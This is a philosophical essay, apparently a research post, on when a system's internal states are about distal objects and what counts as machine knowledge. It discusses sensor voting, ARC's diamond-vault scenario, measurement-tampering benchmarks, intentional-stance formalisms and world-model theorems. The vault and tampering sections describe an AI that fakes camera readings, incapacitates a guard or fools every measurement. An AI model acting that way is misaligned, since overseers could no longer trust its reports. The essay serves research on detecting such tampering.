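| What we compare the cell with | Runs in which they match (%) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 97.2 | 0.82 |
| Any one sensor | 91 | 0.56 |
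| What at least two sensors report | 100 | 1 |

If the cell must be about either the coin or one of the individual sensors, the coin is clearly the better candidate. This is the main attraction of the idea that content becomes distal when a system reaches the same state by different routes. However, the three readings together completely determine the cell's state, so we can say that the cell is about the vote, in which case it is never wrong. Adding more sensors would bring the cell's match with the coin closer to 100 per cent, but its match with the vote would still be exact.

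*Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) develops the idea of different routes for perception. According to Garson, Schulte requires a constancy mechanism, which keeps a representation steady while the sensory input varies. For example, a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. No single retinal image normally causes the perception of that size, so the ball's actual size seems a better candidate for what the perception is about.

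Schulte recognises that one could still list all the retinal images that produce the perception, joined by "or". He rules this out by choosing the most natural of the state's normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. Garson objects that this condition is ad hoc. It is also risky for a physical definition, because the proximal candidate may well be the more natural one when everything is described in physical terms. "At least two sensors report heads" is a short list, and in a real machine it might come down to three voltages, while "There is a chair over there" covers an enormous variety of arrangements of atoms.

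Garson prefers Dretske's own solution, which relies on learning. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn to recognise them by smell as well. Since it can keep adding new signs, no fixed list of sights, sounds and smells describes what its "snake" state responds to, and only the snake stays the same throughout. Similarly, our machine could start counting a fourth sensor's vote once that sensor had agreed with the others often enough.

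But the proximal description "most of the sensors that the machine has recruited report heads" also stays the same. Garson himself says that the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the rat's learning happens to recruit. A defender of distal content can answer that this description leaves out why the machine recruited those sensors, which is that their reports follow the coin. That is a good answer, but it relies on an explanation of the machine's success and no longer on the variety of routes alone.

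The learning requirement also seems too strict for innate senses, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition. A trained network with fixed weights would fail it too, unless we count its earlier training or its ability to adapt to its input.

### Explaining success

If the machine wins a prize whenever its cell matches the coin, it wins 97.2 per cent of the time. The cell matches the vote in every run, so matching the vote can't explain why the machine wins some runs and loses others. Matching the coin does explain this, so on this approach the cell is about the coin.

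Theories of content based on use work roughly this way. Light and retinal images don't feed a frog, so on Millikan's theory the frog's state is about food. Likewise, the bacterium's magnets helped its ancestors only when the magnets led them to oxygen-free water, so the bar magnet causes a real error. On Shea's account, the relation between the cell and the coin is the one that matters to our machine's prize.

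Such theories risk making content too specific. Catching a fly didn't help a frog if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the frog's state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of tracking such a condition only if it received signals carrying information about it, and it receives none.

Neander holds that the content of a perceptual state depends on what the perceptual system was selected to respond to, and she adds a condition to exclude proximal causes such as retinal images. A frog's visual system was selected to respond to certain retinal images because this was a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, and not the other way round, so the frog's visual state is about the things.

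Neander's theory gives a different answer for the bacterium. A lack of oxygen doesn't turn a magnet, so the magnets can't have been selected for responding to it. Oxygen is correlated with the field only because of where the sediment lies.

Schulte tests Neander's condition by imagining an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium and catch only red insects. The toads respond to the potassium by responding to the colour, so Neander's condition implies that their perceptual state represents potassium. But Neander holds that perceptual states represent visible features. Schulte therefore adds a rule that, when two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one, which here is the colour. Garson replies that both descriptions are about the insect, so the case doesn't bear on distal content. He seems right about that, but Neander's condition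 still has a result she doesn't want.

We can explain the machine's success only if we know what counts as success. Suppose the person awarding the prize can't see the coin and instead checks what most of the sensors report. The machine now wins every time because its cell matches the majority report. Anyone who trains an AI system on measurements is in the same position as this judge.

### The diamond in the vault

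*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor receives the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

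Christiano and colleagues think the predictor in some sense knows about the tampering in such cases, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. This is plausible when the tampering affects the video. But if a real diamond and a fake would always produce the same images, the predictor could predict well without distinguishing them.

Unlike the three-sensor machine, the predictor receives the planned actions, which affect both the diamond and the camera, so its information about the diamond doesn't all come through the camera. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't prevent its internal states from carrying more information about the diamond than the images do, though training on images doesn't guarantee that they will.

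To get at what the predictor knows, we could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". People would train it on simple scenes in which they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into terms that people understand.
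- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer in every simple scene, so the training data can't distinguish them. They differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and then the human simulator reports the diamond as safe. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies those mistakes.

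More cameras make tampering harder but do not remove the problem. A guard who goes to look and writes a report is in effect another sensor, and a sufficiently capable system might incapacitate the guard and write the report itself.

Another idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer who thinks of only three others won't notice, so a reporter that imitates this viewer will answer wrongly and be penalized. But a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all hundred will pass the test, and may still be fooled by a trick that no person would think of. Much as with the reply to constancy, a better test removes the simple proximal candidate but leaves a more complicated one.

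The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the main difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define this translation precisely. Intuitively, we would match the predictor's variables with reality and then match reality with the human's variables. A theory of distal content is supposed to explain what that matching consists in.

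### Experiments on measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a testable version of the vault problem. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer that the measurements are meant to reveal. In the trusted examples, the measurements always agree with the truth. In the untrusted ones, all the measurements may be positive when the truth is negative, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. A detector has to tell fake positives from real positives without being trained on the true answers for untrusted examples.

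The researchers made four datasets and trained language models to predict the measurements from the text. The last column of the table gives the probability that a model scored a random untrusted example with all positive measurements above a random untrusted example without all positive measurements. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the model reads | Measurements | True answer | Accuracy at predicting all-positive measurements |
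|---|---|---|---|
| A short program in which a robber and a protector alter a vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | Whether a diamond is in the vault | 0.93 |
| A story about an AI's plan to reach a profit target | An auditor's check of the bank's website, a call to the bank and an analysis of transactions | Whether the AI reaches the target | 0.91 |
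| A text with a list of conditional edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Whether the final condition on the list holds | 0.75 |
| A program with its description and tests | The result of each test | Whether the program is correct | 0.80 |

In one vault program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already changed the code so that the vault always reports the right shine and prints the word "Diamond". All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. For the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the true answers, so those answers are only another model's judgement.

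The simplest approach is to train a detector on the trusted examples and hope that it learns to detect the diamond. It may instead learn to detect positive measurements, which match the diamond's presence in all those examples. On the stories, probes trained this way scored below 0.5 at telling real positives from fake ones, so they tended to rank the fakes above the real ones.

A better method uses disagreement among the measurements. If one is positive and another negative, something like tampering has probably occurred and partly failed. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these mixed cases from consistent ones, then applied it to untrusted examples in which every measurement was positive. They hoped that successful and failed tampering would leave similar traces in the model's activations. Another method trained a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones,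 on the theory that fake positives would look stranger than real ones.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best of the techniques but was far from perfect. A probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect there, so a linear probe could read the information, but it was hard to find without those answers. The probe for evidence of tampering also helped with the edited texts, but no technique beat the simple baselines for judging programs.

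Cases in which all the measurements of the diamond are wrong are a useful test of distal content, meaning content about the object rather than the sensor. A probe that tracks the diamond in those cases can't merely be detecting the model's prediction of the measurements. Someone could still describe what the probe detects as a complicated property of the program's text, since that text is the model's only input.

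Roger and colleagues suspect that two of the datasets are unrealistic because failed tampering in them leaves no strong evidence. They also wrote or generated the examples in advance, so no system was under pressure to avoid detection. A system that learned to tamper only when it could falsify every measurement would produce few of the mixed cases that the most successful probe depends on.

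## Influence on action

If a machine wins a prize whenever its memory cell matches a coin, the need to explain its success is a good reason to say that the cell is about the coin and not the sensors. The same idea can be used to define knowledge as the extent to which a system's actions fit the state of its environment. Flint tried this definition last, and admitted that he had been using it informally to judge the others.

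### The satellite and the go-karts

Flint's first example is a computer that scans the sky for a satellite. It combines many noisy radio observations into an estimate of the satellite's position, and it has only enough power to transmit one message. Before it observes anything, it is about equally likely to succeed wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, it will succeed if the satellite is where it estimated and fail otherwise. Its performance becomes more sensitive to the state of the world as it gains knowledge, although we usually think of knowledge as making us more flexible.

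Flint also compares two go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering. The other drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. Suppose we freeze the world just as each kart enters a right turn and replace the turn with a left one. The kart with the camera has already partly committed to turning right, so it handles the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. The other kart bumps its way round as it would on any left turn.

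### The transplant test

Flint turned this into a test. We let a system settle into one environment, move it suddenly into another, and compare its performance there with that of a system that started there. We then repeat this for many similar environments. If S(e, e′) is the system's score in environment e′ after settling into e, we can write the average performance gap as

G = average of [S(e′, e′) − S(e, e′)]

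over all ordered pairs of different environments. According to the test, a larger gap means more knowledge.

Suppose the satellite has eight possible positions, and the computer locks onto the right one with probability q, with its errors spread evenly over the other seven. If someone moves the satellite just before the computer transmits, the message reaches it with probability (1 − q)/7. The gap is therefore

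G = q − (1 − q)/7 = (8q − 1)/7

This is 0 when the computer does no better than chance (q = 1/8), about 0.89 when q is 0.9, and 1 when the computer is always right.

The next table gives invented times for three go-karts. Lower times are better, so the gap is the average number of seconds a kart loses from the swap.

| Kart | Right turn, normal approach (s) | Right turn, swapped in (s) | Left turn, normal approach (s) | Left turn, swapped in (s) | Average gap (s) |
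|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans its turns | 5 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Bumps into walls | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Bumps into walls and records all sensor data | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The third kart is a data recorder, the counterexample to Flint's previous definition. Its hard drive holds more information about the track than the planning kart's model does, but nothing on the drive affects the steering. The kart's gap is therefore zero, as Flint wanted.

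Averaging over swaps in both directions also removes the effect of damage. If one track has broken glass, a kart that moves from there to a clean track arrives with a flat tyre and loses, say, 3 seconds compared with a kart that started on the clean track. A kart that makes the opposite move, joining the track past the glass, gains 3 seconds compared with one that started there, so the two effects cancel.

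The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because it depends on how slowly the kart corrects itself as well as how much it knows. A kart that noticed the swap and replanned within a tenth of a second would lose less time than one that replanned more slowly, even if both modeled the original turn equally well. Flint pointed out that the test would still detect the quicker kart's knowledge, provided that its model takes some time to build.

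The result also depends on which environments the test includes. Flint imagines someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine and then copes better with modern life. This person would do worse than before in worlds where search engines give false information. If the test includes no such worlds, moving the person between environments makes no difference, and this knowledge scores zero. Knowledge of the laws of physics scores zero for the same reason, as it did with mutual information.

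### A key and a groove

A key cut for one lock opens only that lock. If the locksmith had cut it for a second lock, it would have opened that one instead. With opening the lock as its task, the key has the largest possible gap, 1, but few people would say it knows anything about locks. One could reply that the locksmith has the knowledge. But Flint counts the genome as a store of knowledge, and natural selection also fits a shape to its surroundings, so this reply is awkward for him.

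A ball rolls fast along a groove that bends to the right, with no locksmith involved. If we replace the groove with one that bends to the left, the ball jumps out, but it would have stayed in if it had been in the second groove from the start. The ball's motion therefore fits its environment in the way the test requires. It seems right to object that the ball isn't trying to stay in the groove, so leaving it isn't a failure. But S is a score, and the transplant test provides no way to find out what a system is trying to do.

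### The map that sank

Flint gave up the action criterion because of a counterexample in which a ship maps a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the map. Since nobody's actions depend on the map, moving the ship to another coast would reveal no gap, so the definition implies that no knowledge was accumulating on board.

A commenter called Pattern didn't find this troubling, because the ship was acquiring information, and knowledge may well be lost when its owner dies. Flint replied that we would naturally say the knowledge was lost when the ship sank, but under this definition there was never any knowledge to lose. He added that it wouldn't help to say the ship might have survived, because we can suppose it was always sailing into a storm certain to destroy it.

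Another reply is that the map counts because someone would have used it if the ship had reached port. In a comment on Flint's post, johnswentworth described a model from economics that makes this more precise. A medieval smith chooses an action for every way the world could be, but has to choose the same action for any two worlds he can't tell apart. Suppose his iron is equally likely to be hard or soft, and he makes ten ploughs if he treats it correctly and four if he doesn't. If he can't tell which it is, he averages seven. If he can find out from a note, he makes ten, so the note is worth three ploughs. We can calculate that value even if the smith dies before reading the note.

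The "would have been used" condition also works for the sunken map, but it again counts rocks as having knowledge. If light from the iron has left different microscopic marks on a nearby pebble, the pebble would be worth three ploughs to a smith who could read them. The data recorder also qualifies, since engineers would have used its recordings if they had taken out the hard drive. To exclude the pebble, the condition has to limit what the smith can read, just as usable information needs a limit on its readers. It also needs a rule about which obstacles we may imagine away, since removing the storm seems reasonable but giving the smith an electron microscope doesn't.

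### McCarthy's thermostat

A thermostat acts on its environment and has an obvious candidate for a goal. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considered one that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, including any about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs.

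McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and he chose the example partly to provoke. But thermostats measure temperature in many ways, and the three beliefs he ascribed to them describe what they have in common.

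By the transplant test, however, a thermostat has accumulated almost no knowledge, even though its actions fit the room very well. If we move it from a cold room to a hot one, it soon does what it would have done if it had always been there, like the kart that bumps into walls.

McCarthy also asked about a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. Like the unread map, it no longer affects anything. He wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because describing it this way helps someone repair it. He defended this by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a collection of parts. The distinction would also help separate the map from a pebble, since only the map is made for navigation, but it relies on knowing what a thing is for.

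His more general view bears directly on whether a physical definition is possible. A definition of belief might be a formula that takes the world, the machine, the machine's state and a sentence, and says whether the machine believes the sentence. McCarthy thought that no such general formula exists. He proposed judging whole sets of ascriptions instead, by conditions such as these:

- The beliefs are fairly consistent and include the obvious consequences of one another.
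- They change in reasonable ways, for example in response to observations.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The set contains no more beliefs than are needed to account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

A machine believes something if every reasonably good set of ascriptions includes that belief. McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram, for which people rarely find two different solutions unless the message is very short. The last condition is meant to prevent us from ascribing beliefs to stones that don't change or do anything. But a stone changes when it warms in the sun, so the conditions may still allow us to ascribe some beliefs to it.

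### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what an object will do. We can work from its physical make-up, assume that it will do what it was designed to do, or take the intentional stance. To take the intentional stance, we treat the object as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act on them. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claims that anything for which this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of behaviour is a believer in the fullest sense.

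Dennett himself raised the problem that his intentional strategy, which predicts a thing's behaviour from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, can apply too broadly. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the strategy would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

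Daniel Dennett's account of belief seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone, and who would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss the fact that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, nearly all of which have the same effect on the market. That fact is about physical states and what follows from them, and it holds whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

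McCarthy described a similar case in the Game of Life, the setting Flint later used. He imagined robots that are built from Life cells and know the rule of their world and its initial state. They could simulate its history, but only more slowly than it happens. They also could not have a general shortcut for predicting the future, because a robot could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and goals to the other robots.

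### What richer systems add

Dennett thought we attribute too much to a thermostat when we say it believes the room is too cold, because it has no concept of heat. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we attached it to other devices, so its state is about a particular boiler only because somebody attached it to that boiler.

We could give a thermostat a camera that recognises shivering people, a way to hear complaints about the cold, and enough geographical information to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. We could also let it choose its fuel and check the draught-proofing. The more we add, the fewer other jobs the system could do without a change in its internal organisation. Dennett says that we can eventually call its states beliefs about heat and about this room, but that there is no precise moment when they become beliefs.

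He describes the result as a constraint in two directions. If we fix the state of a rich system, it will work properly only in a very specific environment. If we leave its state free and move it, its senses will detect the change and it will adopt a state that suits the new environment. Flint's gap reflects the first effect and shrinks as the system adapts faster. It would be better to measure the two effects separately, by recording how badly the system performs immediately after the move and how long it takes to recover. A key and a good driver both perform badly at first, but the driver recovers quickly while the key never does.

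*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter limit, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so we learn something by saying that in each case the animal wanted food and did what it thought would provide it. A single mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so there is nothing left for beliefs to unify. The condition also excludes the key and the ball. It makes belief depend on what other explanations are available, but which explanations are available may be a matter of fact.

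### Searle's objection

John Searle thought a theory was discredited if it implied McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He didn't argue for this, but asked readers to consider what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He added that if thermostats had beliefs, the mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

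McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never claimed that all machinery has beliefs. He said that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system. For example, we might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system just to count sets with no members or one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

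A theory has good reason to include simple cases, but that doesn't show that they involve beliefs in the same sense as ours. Searle's more telling point is that we speak of automatic doors and thermostats as knowing things because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. The thermostat's goal came from whoever set the dial. Without that person, the device would still respond to temperature, but nothing it did would count as a failure.

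### Success semantics

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that we could explain a belief's content by asking when the actions it leads to are useful. If a chicken avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it, this is useful just when the caterpillars are poisonous, so we can say the chicken believes they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed the idea into a theory called success semantics, in which a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes in combination with a desire will fulfil that desire.

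One state of the thermostat turns the heating off. If the goal is a comfortable room, this action succeeds when the room is too hot, so the state means "the room is too hot". When the child holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating goes off in a cold room and the action fails, so the state is false. Success semantics therefore allows for misrepresentation, and it makes the state about the room rather than the sensor.

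McCarthy's own heating system illustrates one difficulty with defining a state's truth condition as whatever guarantees success. When his upstairs rooms got too hot, he wondered whether one of the thermostats had a false belief. The cause was a stuck valve, which had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. Under this definition, "too hot" has to mean "too hot, and the valve works", so the state was false after all. Whyte's defenders can assign the condition that the valve works to a separate background belief, but a thermostat has no such belief.

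The more serious objection is that the theory is circular. It defines the content of beliefs in terms of success, and success means fulfilling a desire, which also has content. If the thermostat's goal is to keep its sensor at 20 °C, the candle does not mislead it. Whyte tried to avoid the circularity by defining the content of a desire as whatever normally reinforces the behaviour it produces. This might work for chickens, but not for a thermostat, which doesn't learn. Biological functions could give a thermostat goals only through its designers, and relying on those functions would make knowledge depend on history again.

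### Attributing goals and beliefs together

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute goals and beliefs to a system at the same time, so they don't have to define goals first. They describe a system by its policy, which specifies how likely the system is to take each action after any history of inputs and actions. They then look for a teleo-environment, an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and also sends a success signal that the system can't observe. If no other policy gives a higher probability of at least one success there, we may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and trying to succeed. The real environment can be quite different, so the beliefs can be false.

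The attributed beliefs change over time in an unexpected way. Suppose one of two buttons, A and B, rings a bell in another room, and a machine presses A once and then presses B for ever. We attribute to the machine a 60 per cent belief that A rings the bell. Its policy is optimal because it is certain to ring the bell eventually. But after the first press, a machine that still gave A a 60 per cent chance would be wrong to press only B. To make sense of its behaviour, we have to update the belief as if the first press had failed, which makes the machine certain that B rings the bell. If the original odds were correct, this belief is false 60 per cent of the time.

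McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They prove that it always gives a permissible attribution for the next step, though usually not the only one. For any attribution, they can also construct another that has the same chances of success and works with ordinary Bayesian updating. The machine's behaviour therefore doesn't determine what it believes after the first press.

The framework also does not exclude any system. McGregor and colleagues report that every system has at least a trivial interpretation, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the formal treatment. For example, if success is certain whatever a system does, every policy is optimal. McGregor and colleagues also show that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. A lectern that always stays put has a deterministic policy, so in some imagined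 environment staying put is the only rational thing to do. Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern does not help, because the framework assumes that we already know the whole policy, which leaves nothing to predict. One could require the attributed goals and beliefs to be much simpler than the policy they explain, but that would need a standard of simplicity.

McGregor and colleagues don't regard the multiplicity as a fault. They follow Dennett in treating the intentional stance as a choice, and don't claim to identify which systems are really agents. Flint needs more than a choice of stance. A commenter on *Grokking the intentional stance* argues that calling a system an agent because the stance predicts its behaviour doesn't explain why the stance works, and that we need to know why before relying on the stance in new situations.

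Considering a robot vacuum cleaner's whole policy helps with deception, because the policy includes what the vacuum cleaner would do in situations that its overseers never create. But if the vacuum cleaner has built a model of its owner's psychology that wouldn't affect its actions in any situation, the policy doesn't reveal the model. Every policy is optimal for some task, so anyone who hopes to prove that competent systems must contain models has to specify the tasks first.

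## Theorems that competent systems must contain a model

Several theorems specify tasks and are meant to show that any system good enough at them must contain a model of its surroundings. If they succeed, Flint's supposition that power over an environment requires knowledge of it is partly a mathematical result and not just a plausible guess.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The state S of a system and the response R of a regulator together determine an outcome Z. When a hunter fires at a pheasant, for example, S includes the bird's flight, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z).

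Suppose a greenhouse faces cold, mild or hot weather, all equally likely, and its controller has four possible responses. The table gives the resulting indoor temperature in °C.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the vents | Circulate spring water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Mild | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Hot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

If the controller never acts, the temperature is 10, 20 or 30 °C equally often, and H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and opens the vents in hot weather, the temperature is always 20 °C and H(Z) is zero.

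The theorem says that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state:

R = h(S)

To see why, suppose that a controller sometimes heats in cold weather and sometimes does nothing, which gives 20 °C on some cold days and 10 °C on others. If it always chose whichever of these outcomes was more common overall, the outcomes would vary less, so the original controller isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. A controller that tosses a coin on cold days to choose between heating and spring water is still optimal, but the coin toss doesn't improve regulation. Conant and Ashby call such regulators unnecessarily complex, and remove the randomness by picking one response for each state.

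They concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. But by "model" they mean only that the regulator's response is a function of the system's state, and a constant function meets that definition. A controller that circulates spring water in all weathers is optimal, yet its response carries zero bits about the weather. Low entropy also doesn't make an outcome good, since a greenhouse stuck at 45 °C would have an outcome entropy, H(Z), of zero too. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial, which seems fair.

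### Adding memory and varied goals

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so a regulator that just copied its input could count as a model. He first changed the setup so that the regulator receives only data about the state and tries to maximise expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then responds identically to any data that give the same posterior probabilities for the system's possible states. It behaves as if it calculated those probabilities, but it need not calculate them internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also drops the original assumption that the state and the response completely determine the outcome.

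Wentworth obtained a stronger result by adding memory. Suppose the controller receives data in the morning about the chance of frost that night, and learns only in the evening which plants are in the greenhouse. If heating always costs a fifth as much as the damage it would prevent, the controller should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 0.2. It can do this with one bit of memory and needn't remember whether the chance was 0.3 or 0.6. But if heating sometimes costs half as much as the damage, it must remember which, because only 0.6 would then justify heating. If any ratio of heating cost to damage might come up, it has to remember the probability itself.

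In general, Wentworth proved that the memory must correspond one to one with the posterior under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator has to keep some of the first round until it decides.
- It keeps as little information as possible.
- The later information selects among tasks that are varied enough for any two different posteriors to require different decisions in at least one task.

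This is a much better sense of "model", because the requirement to store as little as possible excludes a data recorder that stores all the morning's measurements and calculates the chance of frost in the evening. However, few real systems store the minimum or decide perfectly, and anyone applying the theorem must already know which part of the system is its memory.

### Coping with changes to the environment

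*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from a different kind of competence. It describes the environment as a causal network, which specifies which variables directly cause which others and how likely each variable's values are given its causes. An agent observes some variables and makes a decision. Someone then changes the environment by intervening on variables, for instance by fixing a variable's value, either always or with a certain probability. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions.

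Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision affects its utility without changing the environment, as in diagnosis or prediction, and that the best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. They proved that, for almost all such tasks, if an agent remains optimal after every intervention of this kind, its decisions determine the whole causal network behind the utility, including relations among variables that the agent never observes.

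Suppose a doctor has to guess whether a patient is ill, and 20 per cent of patients are. We then tell the doctor that an accident has given the disease to a randomly chosen fraction q of all patients. The probability of illness becomes 0.2 + 0.8q, so the best guess changes from "healthy" to "ill" when q passes 0.375. Anyone who sees where the doctor's guess changes can calculate the original 20 per cent. Other interventions reveal what causes what. If everyone on a ward has taken a cough suppressant, a good doctor stops treating the lack of a cough as a sign of health, but doesn't conclude that the suppressant has cured anyone.

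If the agent's expected utility can fall short of the best possible by up to δ, its decisions determine only an approximate network. For small δ, the bound on the network's probability errors grows in proportion to δ, and the network may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for near-optimal decisions after such changes.

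An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change need not contain a model. The theorem also doesn't cover tasks in which actions change the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that it could. The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

### Reaching many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that act on their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least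 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

An estimate P̂ obtained from the agent's choices then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. A robot must commit to either "at most r openings" or "more than r openings", then press the button ten times. The probability of more than two openings is 62 per cent, and the probability of more than three is 35 per cent. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more" when r is 2 and "at most" when r is 3, and these choices show that the door opens about three times in ten.

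For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101 guarantee an error of at most 0.075. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound rises to 0.22 at the same depth and returns to 0.075 only at a depth of 901. Even a fairly unsuccessful agent must therefore have an accurate model if it achieves long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is almost five times that probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

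Agents that pursue only immediate goals do not have to contain such a model. To reach a certain state at the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues proved that no useful bounds on the probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices.

They also tested a simplified version of their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

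### Agents that act at random or see little

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below ½. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, so nothing could be learned from its choices. For deterministic agents, the paper also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks as log n / n.

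His result for agents that see only part of their environment is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can place the right bet and then move at random until it has made the required attempts, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that this works because success depends on the real states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals referred only to observations, such an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the states. The coin machine had the same problem, because whether its memory was about the coin or the sensors depended on what the judge checked.

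Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only a low average failure rate over a set of bets, which we can write as d. One version of the resulting bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5d

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. Unlike the error in Richens and colleagues' theorem, this bound doesn't approach zero as the goals get longer. An agent with a good average can fail every bet about some transitions and know nothing about them.

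Nayebi proved that an agent with partial information can achieve a low failure rate only if its memory distinguishes between histories that require different bets. This result is more directly about the agent's internal states. But even an agent that is optimal on all the bets may not know what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. If each of two buttons opens a door half the time, the agent can't tell from those rates whether the second would have worked on an occasion when the first failed.

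### A theorem for embodied agents

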